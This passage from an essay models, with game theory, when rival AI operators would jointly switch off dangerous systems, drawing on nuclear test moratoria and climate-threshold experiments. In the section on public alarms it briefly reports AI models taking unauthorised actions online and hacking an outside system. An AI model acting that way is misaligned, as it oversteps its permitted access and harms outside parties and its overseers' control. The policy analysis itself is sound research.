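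Now suppose each operator has only its own estimate of H, which may be slightly too high or too low. The errors are independent, and neither operator has any other reason to expect a particular figure. An operator with an estimate of 10 therefore thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below 10.

An operator whose estimate is well below 7.5 will run, because running is dominant there. An operator whose estimate is exactly 7.5 would stop only if it were certain that its rival would stop too. It sees at least a 50% chance that its rival has a lower estimate and will run, so it runs. An operator with a slightly higher estimate can work this out, so it sees about a 50% chance that its rival will run. It would stop only if it were nearly certain that its rival would stop, so it runs as well.

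The same reasoning applies to each slightly higher estimate until a half chance of the rival stopping is enough. The trust an operator needs falls as the harm rises:

| Estimate of H | How sure the operator must be that its rival will stop |
|---|---|
| 7.5 | 100% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 30 | 0% |

A similar argument works downward from 30. An operator with an estimate just below 30 thinks there is about a half chance that its rival will stop. Even a very small chance would be enough to make stopping the better choice, so it stops. An operator with a slightly lower estimate then does better by stopping too, and so on down. The two arguments meet at 12, so there is only one equilibrium, where each operator stops if its estimate is above 12 and runs if it is below.

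The figure of 12 also follows from the payoffs. An operator whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off gives its rival a 50% chance of stopping, and must expect the same average payoff from stopping as from running. Stopping brings 0 if the rival stops and −2 − 0.8H if it runs, for an average of −1 − 0.4H. Running brings 6 − 0.8H if the rival stops and 4 − H if it runs, for an average of 5 − 0.9H. The averages are equal when H is 12. If the estimates can be wrong by up to 1, the exact cut-off is 11.8, and it approaches 12 as the errors shrink.

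When H is between 7.5 and 12, both operators would keep a joint halt once it existed, but neither will start one. At H = 10, each gets −6 instead of 0. This can happen even if both know the game is an assurance game. Suppose estimates of H can be wrong by up to 1 and one operator's estimate is 10. That operator knows H is at least 9, but its rival's estimate could be as low as 8, in which case the rival could not rule out an H of 7, where running is dominant. So the operator knows a joint halt would hold, but it can't be sure its rival knows this.

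More accurate tests do not solve the problem. If the errors are at most 0.1, the operator knows that its rival knows that a joint halt would hold, and that the rival knows that it knows, but this chain still ends after about a dozen steps. Few executives reason that far, but the problem arises even if they only suspect that a rival with a slightly milder test result would keep its system running.

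In any assurance game in the shutdown model, the cut-off is H2 = 2k, which is also where mutual shutdown becomes the risk-dominant equilibrium. Anything that reduces the advantage of running alone therefore lowers the cut-off by twice as much. If a falls from 2 to 1, k falls from 6 to 5 and the cut-off falls from 12 to 10.

Near the cut-off, small errors in the operators' estimates can lead one to stop while the other keeps running. If H is exactly 12, each operator's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it. Both stop a quarter of the time, both run a quarter of the time, and only one stops half the time. The one that stops gets −11.6, while its rival gets −3.6.

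The argument from the top also requires both operators to take seriously the possibility that H is above 30, where stopping is better even if the rival keeps running. If a second system added no harm, as the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Papenhausen assume for a second racer, stopping alone would not be worthwhile at any level of danger. It would then still be an equilibrium for both operators to run whatever their estimates, and private estimates would rule out some joint halts but would not guarantee any.

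### The laboratory test

In the best-known application of global games, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modelled traders deciding whether to bet against a currency whose value a government is defending (*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, 1998). The bet pays only if enough other traders make it too. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested this kind of model in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004).

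Their subjects, in groups of 15, chose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid a fixed amount, either 20 or 50. The risky option paid Y, an amount drawn at random between 10 and 90, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer people had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In some sessions everyone saw Y, and in others each person saw only a private number within 10 of it. The safe option corresponds to running an AI system, and the risky one to switching it off in the hope that others will too.

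In one version, the safe option paid 20, and when Y was 44, at least nine people had to take the risk for it to pay off. If everyone saw Y, there were two equilibria for any Y between 20 and 76: everyone takes the risk, or everyone plays safe. If each person instead saw only a very accurate private estimate of Y, the theory predicts that people would play safe below a single cut-off of 44 and take the risk above it.

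Most people behaved as if they had a cut-off, taking the risk when the number they saw was high enough. Raising the safe payment raised the cut-offs, as predicted. It made only a small difference whether people saw the same number or private ones. Groups in which everyone saw Y took the risk at somewhat lower values than the global-game prediction, which brought them closer to the outcome that was best for all. Groups with private numbers were closer to the prediction. Behaviour was about as predictable in both cases, although the theory allows more than one outcome when everyone sees Y.

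Experiments with two players are closer to the case of two rival operators, but they have had conflicting results. In *Equilibrium Selection through Incomplete Information in Coordination Games* (2007), Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter found that experienced players converged on the global-game prediction. In *Sentiments, Strategic Uncertainty, and Information Structures in Coordination Games* (2020), Szkup and Trevino found that players with very accurate private information came close to the outcome that was best for both, not the risk-dominant one. The cut-off of 12 may therefore be too pessimistic for operators with good tests. But subjects playing for small sums risk little by trusting a stranger, and they know the rules exactly. AI operators may also be unsure how much danger it takes to cause a catastrophe. Other researchers have tested this kind of uncertainty in groups.

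### When a public alarm helps

Each operator learns from a public alarm about the danger and about what its rival now believes. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much evidence about AI risk as possible. Cotra explains that companies find it socially and legally hard to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other mainly from what is public. Publication gives them common knowledge, so each knows what the others know.

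OpenAI's announcement also led Anthropic to look for evidence already in its own records. In the following weeks, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests, and Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). One company's disclosure can thus improve its rivals' estimates of the danger from their own systems.

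Its effect on a joint halt depends on what each operator then expects the other to do. If an operator thinks its rival will stop with probability p, stopping is better when H is greater than 30/(1 + 3p):

| Chance that the rival stops | Stopping is better if H is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30 |
| 30% | 15.8 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 70% | 9.7 |
| 90% | 8.1 |
| 100% | 7.5 |

Suppose H is 10. If the operators have only private estimates of H, both keep running. If an inspector they both trust announces the figure to them at the same time, a joint halt becomes an equilibrium again. They will stop if the announcement makes each more than 67 percent sure that the other will stop, which is more likely if the inspector also announces a date for switching off or if one operator has already visibly halted. A public announcement is most useful when H is between 7.5 and 12. Below 7.5, publishing the true figure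 cannot sustain a halt, because each operator does better by running whatever the other does.

If H is above 12, an alarm can make matters worse. Suppose H is 14. Without the alarm, both operators would have stopped because of their private estimates. Once the figure is public, both running is also an equilibrium. If commentators treat the alarm as the start of a race, each operator may come to see only a 30 percent chance that the other will stop. Each would then stop only if H were above 15.8, so both run, even though each is right about the danger and about what the other will do.

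Public reassurance can have the same effect, even when it is wrong. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Morris and Shin showed that people who want to match each other give public information more weight than its accuracy justifies, because it helps them predict what others will do. If most of the industry says its models are safe, an operator with an alarming test result may suspect that its rival's result was milder. It then thinks the rival is more likely than not to keep running, and it needs stronger evidence of danger before it will stop.

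An alarm is therefore more likely to lead to a joint halt if it also shows what the operator raising it will do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Within days, news outlets also reported its decision to halt some internal work involving the model. Rivals could treat the halt as evidence that OpenAI believed its own warning, but a partial halt by one company was little evidence of whether it would join a full one. Anthropic distinguishes a company's own pauses from an industry-wide slowdown, which it thinks would need a way to verify compliance. Many AI researchers and executives later called for such a slowdown.

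### Why chicken needs a different method

The argument for a single cut-off works only if each operator is more willing to stop when its rival is more likely to stop. It fails in chicken, where the reverse is true.

Suppose that one system alone causes only 20 percent of H, with k still at 6. Stopping is now better when H is above 7.5 if the rival is running, but only when H is above 30 if the rival is off. Between these values, the game is chicken. An operator that thinks its rival is 50 percent likely to stop would again be indifferent at H = 12.

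But if both operators planned to stop above 12, neither would want to keep to the plan. Suppose each estimate is off by at most 0.5. An operator with an estimate of 13 can be sure that its rival's estimate is at least 12, so it expects the rival to stop. It then expects about 3.4 from running and 0 from stopping, so it runs instead of stopping as planned. An operator with an estimate of 11 expects its rival to run. It then expects about −4.2 from stopping and about −7 from running, so it stops instead of running as planned.

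Other equilibria remain, in which one operator stops whenever its estimate is above about 7.5 and the other keeps running until its own is above about 30. Either operator can take either role, and slight errors in their estimates do not determine which. If the operators have unequal stakes, Carlsson and van Damme's method can sometimes pick one of these outcomes. But the operators must consider it possible that their positions differ so much that one would always run and the other would always stop.

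Publishing the danger doesn't determine which operator stops either. If both learn that H is 15, each still wants the other to stop first. The *Axios* headline about OpenAI blinking first presented the company's training pause as a move in a game of chicken. Anthropic also paused, but that doesn't show the headline was wrong, because Anthropic had found incidents of its own and may have paused for that reason alone.

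## The Soviet nuclear test moratorium of 1985: reassuring a rival by stopping first

A side that stops first may hope to reassure its rival so that the rival stops too. The Soviet Union tried this with nuclear tests in August 1985. It held no tests for more than 18 months while the United States kept testing, then resumed in February 1987.

A test moratorium is closer to a pause in AI development than to a shutdown, because both countries kept their existing weapons ready for use. But once-secret papers from both governments are now public, so historians can compare what the Soviet leaders intended with what the Americans believed.

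### The offer and the answer

Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader that March, announced the moratorium on 29 July. The Soviet diplomat Safronchuk (1985) passed the text to the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. In it, Gorbachev promised to halt all nuclear explosions from 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until 1 January 1986. The halt would last longer if the United States stopped testing too.

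President Reagan had just invited Soviet experts to measure an American test. Reagan's staff were already preparing the offer on 18 July, according to Matlock's *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* (1985), so it was not a reply to the moratorium. The two leaders' letters crossed. Reagan wanted better ways to verify limits on testing, while Gorbachev wanted the tests to end, and neither offer gave the other side what it had asked for.

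Washington publicly rejected the moratorium. A draft letter to Gorbachev from that August, in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (5)* (1985), gives two reasons for doubting it. Gorbachev had announced it immediately, which looked like propaganda, and the Soviet Union had apparently hurried through its essential tests for the year beforehand. Any rush must have been short, since the Soviet Union tested only 10 times in 1985, against 24 in 1987. The Americans were thinking about publicity too, and a covering memo for Reagan points out that their position would look stronger if Gorbachev refused the private talks proposed in the draft.

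In December Gorbachev also offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt. According to Time, the administration then began to pay attention, because Soviet governments had refused such visits for 25 years. It kept testing, however. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, finally to 1 January 1987, and the State Department repeated that a halt was not in American interests, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reported.

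By then the halt worried people in Moscow. A US government analysis of Soviet media, in the Reagan Library's *USSR* (1986), quotes a general who said that the side that stops testing "falls significantly behind", and a commentator who doubted that "our military comrades are happy about it". In December 1986 five senior officials proposed resuming tests after the first American test of 1987, and returning to the moratorium whenever the United States stopped. In their secret memo, the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), they counted 23 American tests during the moratorium and warned that holding off longer might harm Soviet security. The first Soviet test followed on 26 February 1987.

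### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union had made the Americans a similar offer in March 1958, when it announced that it would stop testing. It had just finished a large series of tests, and an American series was due to begin soon. The United States went ahead with its series, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn.

A joint halt then began in November 1958, as the two countries and Britain were starting talks on a test ban. It lasted almost three years without a treaty. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but it did not. The halt also continued after France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

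The Soviet Union ended an earlier test moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, with a series of tests it had prepared in secret. The United States responded with an underground test two weeks later, but could not begin its own series in the atmosphere until April 1962. A country that lets its preparations lapse during a halt therefore cannot quickly match a rival that resumes testing.

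In December 1985 the White House cited this episode as proof that moratoria cannot be relied on, pointing to some 40 Soviet explosions within several weeks (Reagan Library, 1985). Those explosions are a reasonable ground for suspicion, though neither side had cheated for nearly three years before them. The episode suggests that an informal halt can last while both sides see little to gain by breaking it, and that neither should expect much warning when this changes.

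### What each side thought the other wanted

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two explanations of hostility between states. In the spiral model, both states want security, but each mistakes the other's defensive measures for aggression, so a concession can calm them. In the deterrence model, one state is aggressive and takes a concession as a sign of weakness. Jervis also argued that leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume the other side knows it too, and so they read its precautions as hostility.

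American officials in 1985 mostly reasoned as the deterrence model would suggest. The following April, the CIA (1986) judged that economic problems alone would not make Soviet leaders offer substantial concessions in arms control, and pointed to their continued purchases of strategic weapons. This focus on weapons is consistent with *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013), a study of some 30,000 documents that supports the view that observers attend selectively to evidence about an adversary's intentions. Intelligence agencies tend to look at the adversary's weapons, while leaders tend to rely on their own vivid impressions.

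Soviet officials were no surer about Reagan. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, asked its agents whether the American missile defence programme might be disinformation meant to extract concessions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Mutually Assured Misperception on SDI*. On Soviet television in August 1986, one commentator portrayed the whole Reagan administration as opposed to arms control, and two others disagreed with him.

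Neither explanation of the moratorium was entirely wrong, since a government can want good publicity for a halt and still be willing to keep it. In the December 1986 memo, Soviet officials were very concerned with the "positive foreign policy result", which fits the American suspicion of propaganda, but they were also prepared to stop testing again if the United States did.

### When a signal is worth believing

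Kydd (2000), a political scientist who applied his theory to Gorbachev, asks when a state can reassure a mistrustful rival by making a sacrifice. He argues that this works only if trustworthy states are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A state willing to cooperate can then send a signal that a state planning to exploit its rival usually wouldn't.

The first section's assurance game shows how this could work. A willing operator gets −6 if both systems run and 0 if both are off, so it gains 6 by persuading its rival to stop. An exploiter that values running at 7 instead of 4 gains only 4 if it persuades its rival to stop and then keeps running, because its payoff rises from −3 to 1. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by 5 is therefore worth sending only for the willing operator.

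Real signals don't perfectly separate willing rivals from exploiters, because some exploiters expect to gain more than others. Suppose willing rivals always send the signal, exploiters send it a quarter of the time, and an operator thinks its rival is equally likely to be either. Out of 200 such rivals, 100 willing ones and 25 exploiters would send the signal, so a rival that sends it is 80 percent likely to be willing. This is above the 67 percent needed in the assurance game.

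| Chance that the rival is willing, before the signal | After it, if exploiters always send it | If half of them do | If a quarter do | If a tenth do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 91% |

The 67 percent threshold applies to the chance that the rival will actually stop, and a willing rival stops only if it trusts the other side in turn. If the chance that the rival is willing is 80 percent after the signal, the signal is enough only if a willing rival would follow through more than 83 percent of the time.

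The test moratorium was a weak signal by this standard. It won praise abroad whether or not Gorbachev was sincere, and he could end it at any time, so an exploiter might well have made the same offer. A government that initially put the chance that he was sincere at 20 percent, and thought exploiters would nearly always make such an offer, had almost no reason to change its estimate.

Kydd's account of the end of the Cold War gives more weight to the Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe, which were much harder to reverse. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) examines nine cases of Soviet reassurance and concludes instead that American policymakers believed a signal when Soviet leaders risked their own political position, for example by acting against the army's interests. He counts the 1988 troop cut as a signal that the Americans read correctly.

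The moratorium, which is not one of Bowen's nine cases, does not fit his theory well. By August 1986 Gorbachev was upsetting some of his officers, and American analysts noticed, but the administration did not change its policy. Perhaps the political risk he was taking was too small to convince the administration, or perhaps it would have kept testing even if it had believed him.

### Stopping first in the three games

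Reassurance helps only if mistrust is what keeps the rival running. With the harms from the first section, one operator visibly switches off, and its rival then chooses:

| Game | Rival's payoff if it stops too | Rival's payoff if it runs alone | Rival's choice | Best reply of the operator that stopped first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 0 | −2 | Stops | Stay off |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 3 | Runs | Restart (−2 instead of −5) |
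| Chicken | 0 | 4 | Runs | Stay off (−4 instead of −6) |

In the assurance game, stopping first reassures the rival, which then stops too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival exploits the halt until the first operator restarts. In chicken, the rival knows that the first operator has no reason to restart, so it can treat the halt as a surrender.

The Soviet Union's conduct fits the preferences of an assurance game. It was ready to stop testing if the United States stopped and to test if the United States tested. The United States seems to have preferred testing in either case. In its December 1985 statement, the White House argued that testing would be necessary for as long as the country relied on nuclear weapons to deter attack, and that a complete ban was a long-term goal. If the United States did prefer to test regardless, even a perfectly convincing Soviet signal would not have stopped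 it. Officials who distrust a rival also have reason to call their own tests essential, so it is impossible to fully separate distrust from a preference for testing using the papers alone. But the offer of inspections addressed the distrust directly, and the United States kept testing.

The moratorium may still have affected later diplomacy. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to hold new talks on testing. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Settle All Major Issues for A-Arms Treaty* described the terms as roughly halfway between their positions.

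A unilateral step succeeded quickly in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush told Gorbachev that the United States would withdraw many of its deployed nuclear weapons, and on 5 October Gorbachev announced matching cuts, according to the History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). This is a closer parallel to switching off AI than the test moratorium is, because it took weapons out of service. It was also an easier case, because the Soviet Union was breaking up, both leaders feared losing control of short-range weapons, and neither had much use for them, so each had little to lose by giving them up.

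### Promises about powerful AI

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply signalling theory to the harder problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use far superior AI to threaten their survival. The United States would keep its AI running, so its promise would be about how it uses the system.

In their model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal. Its rival then either starts a preventive war, which harms both, or waits. If the rival waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost, a classification they take from the political scientist Kai Quek:

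| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example | Can it make restraint credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Reputation staked on a public pledge | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow published rules | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | No |
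| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | AI chips held in another country | Yes, on the same condition as tying hands |

Sunk costs fail to reassure a rival because an aggressive government will spend any sum that a restrained one would. Suppose the United States would lose 20 in a war, and an aggressive government would value domination at 30. A restrained government would spend up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would spend up to 50 to avoid the war and also dominate.

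Sunk costs work better in the shutdown example, where being believed is worth 6 to the willing operator and 4 to the exploiter. But if the exploiter values the advantage of running alone (a) at 7 instead of 2, being believed is worth 9 to it, and any sunk cost high enough to deter it would also deter the willing operator. Spending money to prove good faith therefore works worst when a lead in AI could be decisive.

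A penalty of 30 or more also solves the problem, because both kinds of government then make the promise and keep it. The rival never finds out which kind it faces, but it doesn't need to. It is hard, however, to make the penalty large enough. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not care what others thought of it. Sums that look large today might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

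A restrained government may also turn aggressive later. Patell and Guest calculate that its rival should wait only if the chance of this is below the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If those losses are 20 and 50, the limit is 40 percent. This seems to understate the value of penalties, because a penalty of 30 would restrain a government that turned aggressive later as well as one that had been aggressive all along. The main danger is a later government that values domination at more than 30.

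They consider steps the United States could take soon, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. They regard each as too weak alone but think several together might be enough. One past war powers bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week, and an AI attack might meet neither condition. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were close.

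Patell and Guest's more ambitious ideas include weapons that physically cannot strike first, and a mechanism that would disable important American assets after a first strike. They find deposits more promising than most signals. As a deposit, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. Patell and Guest acknowledge that Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this now.

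They are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure of the danger. Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 40 percent chance of being dominated. If it thinks the United States has only an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, it would hold off even if it were 80 percent sure that the United States would abuse that advantage. Modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent an attack.

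### Costly signals from an operator that switches off

Because an operator can restart so quickly, a halt may prove little. Suppose the payoffs in the assurance game are for one year, and a halt by one operator would persuade its rival to stop for the following year. Being off alone leaves a willing operator 4 a year worse off than if both were running (−10 against −6). The exploiter loses 7 (−10 against −3) because it values running more. A week's halt therefore loses the willing operator about 0.08 and the exploiter about 0.13, and both would accept those losses for gains of 6 and 4.

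The halt has to last about seven months before an exploiter would lose more than it could gain, while a willing operator could bear up to 18 months. A long halt is therefore a better signal than burning money, which costs both the same. Proposals for one AI company to pause first would not work if a rival could gain a decisive lead within seven months.

Acts that are harder to reverse could speed things up:

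| Act | What a willing operator gives up | Time needed to reverse it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing a halt | Almost nothing | None | Anyone can do it |
| Deleting the model | The cost of training it again | Months | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |
| Admitting a rival's inspectors | Some secrecy | Days | Hidden systems elsewhere |
| Moving the chips into another country's custody | The use of the chips | Weeks or months | The operator cannot answer cheating quickly |
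| Training staff to work without AI | Wages and training | Years | An exploiter may do it as a precaution |

Like any fallback, training staff also lowers v, so a rival that can see the staff at work does not have to guess about motives.

A deposit can work even when a signal with a sunk cost cannot. In the prisoner's dilemma, a deposit of more than 3 would be enough to keep an operator's system off. A willing operator can afford a large deposit because it expects to get the money back. It must also get the deposit back if the rival keeps running. Otherwise it would have to either lose the deposit or stay off alone. Both sides would therefore need a custodian they trusted to decide, within days, which of them had restarted first.

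## Climate-threshold experiments: how groups act when a catastrophe can be averted

The Soviet test moratorium happened once, so nobody can know how often such an offer would succeed. Researchers who study climate negotiations have built a game they can repeat with many groups. The players can avert a shared catastrophe only if enough of them give something up.

Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Students played in groups of six, starting with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept what they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all their remaining money, and they knew the odds from the start.

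| Chance of losing the rest | Average left to each if nobody pays | Left to each if all pay €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 percent risk, the players were better off missing the target, as in deadlock. At 50 percent, reaching it was worth no more on average than paying nothing. Groups had much to gain by cooperating only at 90 percent, and half of the groups facing that risk still failed.

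The 90 percent version is an assurance game with six players. Suppose, for simplicity, that each player chooses once between paying €20 and paying nothing. A player who pays keeps €20 if the other five all pay, and €2 on average if any of them doesn't. A player who pays nothing keeps €4 on average whatever the others do. Paying is therefore the better choice if the chance that all five others will pay is above 11 percent. If the five decide independently and are equally likely to pay, each must be about 64 percent likely to do so. With only one other player, 11 percent would be enough. A joint halt among six AI operators would similarly require more trust in each of them than a halt between two.

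### Known and unknown thresholds

In Milinski's game, everyone knew how much the group had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared this with a game in which nobody knew the amount. They found that fear of a known threshold turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, which groups usually solve. They also found that uncertainty about where the threshold lies turns it back into a prisoner's dilemma, but uncertainty about how bad the loss would be does not.

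A second experiment shows how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to change how groups act. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips, of which the first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost €15 from a separate €20 that they could not spend on chips.

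When the threshold is 150 chips and everyone knows it, players end up with €32.50 each if they all contribute 15 chips and €16 each if nobody contributes. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves 95 cents (the €1 price less the 5 cents it would have earned) but loses €15 because the group falls one chip short. Each player therefore does best by contributing 15 chips if the others do, but also by contributing nothing if nobody else contributes.

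In the other versions, the players knew only a range, and a computer picked the threshold from it afterwards. A group that wanted to be safe had to reach the top of the range. Holding back one chip still saved 95 cents, but it now added only a small chance of losing €15:

| Threshold | Added chance of catastrophe from one missing chip | Average loss to the player who holds it back | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
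|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10% | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 5% | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 3.3% | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1% | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The theory predicts that cooperation will break down when the range is wider than 15.8 chips, because the average loss then falls below 95 cents. The results fit this prediction closely. When the range was 10 chips, the six groups that fell short of complete safety still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. When it was 20, no group avoided catastrophe.

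Beyond the dividing line, the players were in a prisoner's dilemma. Even with the widest range, each player would have ended up with €30 if the group had contributed all 200 chips, compared with €20 if it had contributed only the cheap ones. But each player did better by holding back. Most of those facing the widest range contributed either nothing or ten chips.

The players had announced non-binding pledges before contributing. In a questionnaire afterwards, those who had faced a known threshold or the narrowest range said they had used pledges mainly to show what they intended to contribute. Those who had faced wider ranges said they had mainly wanted to get others to contribute. A promise to switch off AI is likewise probably more reliable when the operator making it has its own reasons to keep it.

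The two kinds of uncertainty differ in how they affect how much a single chip matters. If the loss is equally likely to be anything from €10 to €20, it still averages €15, and a player who leaves the group one chip short of a known threshold still causes the whole loss. If the threshold's location is uncertain, each chip only slightly changes the chance of the loss.

The two-operator shutdown model shows the same effect. Keep v at 4 and the private stake at 6, and suppose a catastrophe would cost each operator 10:

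| What the operators know | H1 | H2 | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running system is enough to cause it | 10 | 10 | Assurance game |
| It takes two running systems | 0 | 10 | Chicken |
| Either is equally likely | 5 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the last row, each system adds 5 to the expected harm, which is less than the stake, so both operators run. If they know that one system is enough but think the catastrophe might cost either 5 or 15, the average is still 10 and the game is still an assurance game. (This assumes that they share the same information, since private estimates of the danger can prevent a halt by themselves.)

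With two operators, a bad enough catastrophe makes both stop, even if they don't know how many running systems would cause it. If each would lose more than 12, each running system adds more than 6 to an operator's expected loss, which outweighs the 6 gained by running it. Getting ten operators to stop is much harder. Suppose each would lose 50 in a catastrophe. If one running system is enough to cause it, an operator that restarts alone gains 6 and loses 50, so a joint halt holds. If the number of systems needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, each running system adds only 5 to an operator's expected loss, and all ten run. All ten would stop only if each stood to lose more than 60.

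Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries can rely on fear of crossing a threshold only if they know fairly precisely where it is. Otherwise, countries need to set their own penalties. The two cite the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and uses trade restrictions to deter countries from staying outside the treaty.

### A warning halfway through

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as the world approaches it. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether this information can rescue cooperation in groups that start out very uncertain about the threshold. Groups of six played ten rounds with A$40 per player, and a group that missed the target lost 90 percent of its remaining money. Before the sixth round, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the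 range of possible thresholds.

| What the group knew about the target | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning had little effect. The more precise one clearly raised payments in the second half of the game, but the rise from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance because only ten groups played each version.

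Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132, or $22 per member, that would have guaranteed they avoided the loss. In their proposals, the groups tended to aim for about $120, which left an even chance of catastrophe. Operators who learn roughly where a danger begins may likewise agree to halt only enough systems to reach the middle of the estimate.

Uncertainty reduced groups' chances less here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where groups with the widest range had almost no chance of escaping. One likely reason is that players could see each other's payments and respond. They paid about nine times the $11 that the theory predicts for self-interested players facing the full range. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues had earlier run the versions without warnings in *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), and their groups also had about a 42 percent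 chance of escaping under uncertainty.

But the result of this comparison depends partly on the ranges of possible targets. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, every dollar raised the chance of averting catastrophe, whereas the first 100 chips from Barrett and Dannenberg's groups did not. If the range had been $80 to $160, where the top is twice the bottom, as with 100 to 200 chips, the same $101 would have given only about a 27 percent chance of success.

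Governments can't remove the uncertainty about where danger begins just by agreeing on a limit. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 set a limit of 2°C for global warming, but as Hurlstone and colleagues point out, scientists don't agree that danger begins there, and a year later negotiators were discussing 1.5°C. An AI treaty could similarly limit the number of chips in use or how much AI research AI may do by itself. If an operator thinks the real danger could begin anywhere between half and twice the agreed limit, going slightly over it adds little to the expected harm. The treaty would then need penalties, even though everyone agreed on the limit.

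Better warnings may also come too late to act on, because the surest way to find out where a threshold lies is to get closer to it. Warnings can also be false or never come.

### Unequal players and the first move

Players with equal means can settle on equal shares. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) studied what happens when some players have already paid more than others. Each group had a known target of €120 and a 50 percent risk of losing everything if it missed the target. A computer made the payments for the first three rounds, and in the unequal groups it took €12 from each of the three "poor" players and nothing from the three "rich" ones. In some groups, players could also announce twice how much they planned to pay.

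| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If all six players paid €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would end with €26, compared with an average of €20 if everyone stopped paying. A poor player would average €14 either way, and so had nothing to gain from an equal split. The rich could make the deal worthwhile for the poor by paying about €3 a round and leaving the poor to pay about €1.

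In the groups that succeeded, rich and poor players had each paid about €20 in total by the end. In the groups that failed, the rich had paid less than €13 each and the poor more than €18. In the first round in which players could choose how much to pay, rich players already paid more in groups that went on to succeed (€3.17 on average) than in groups that failed (€2.06).

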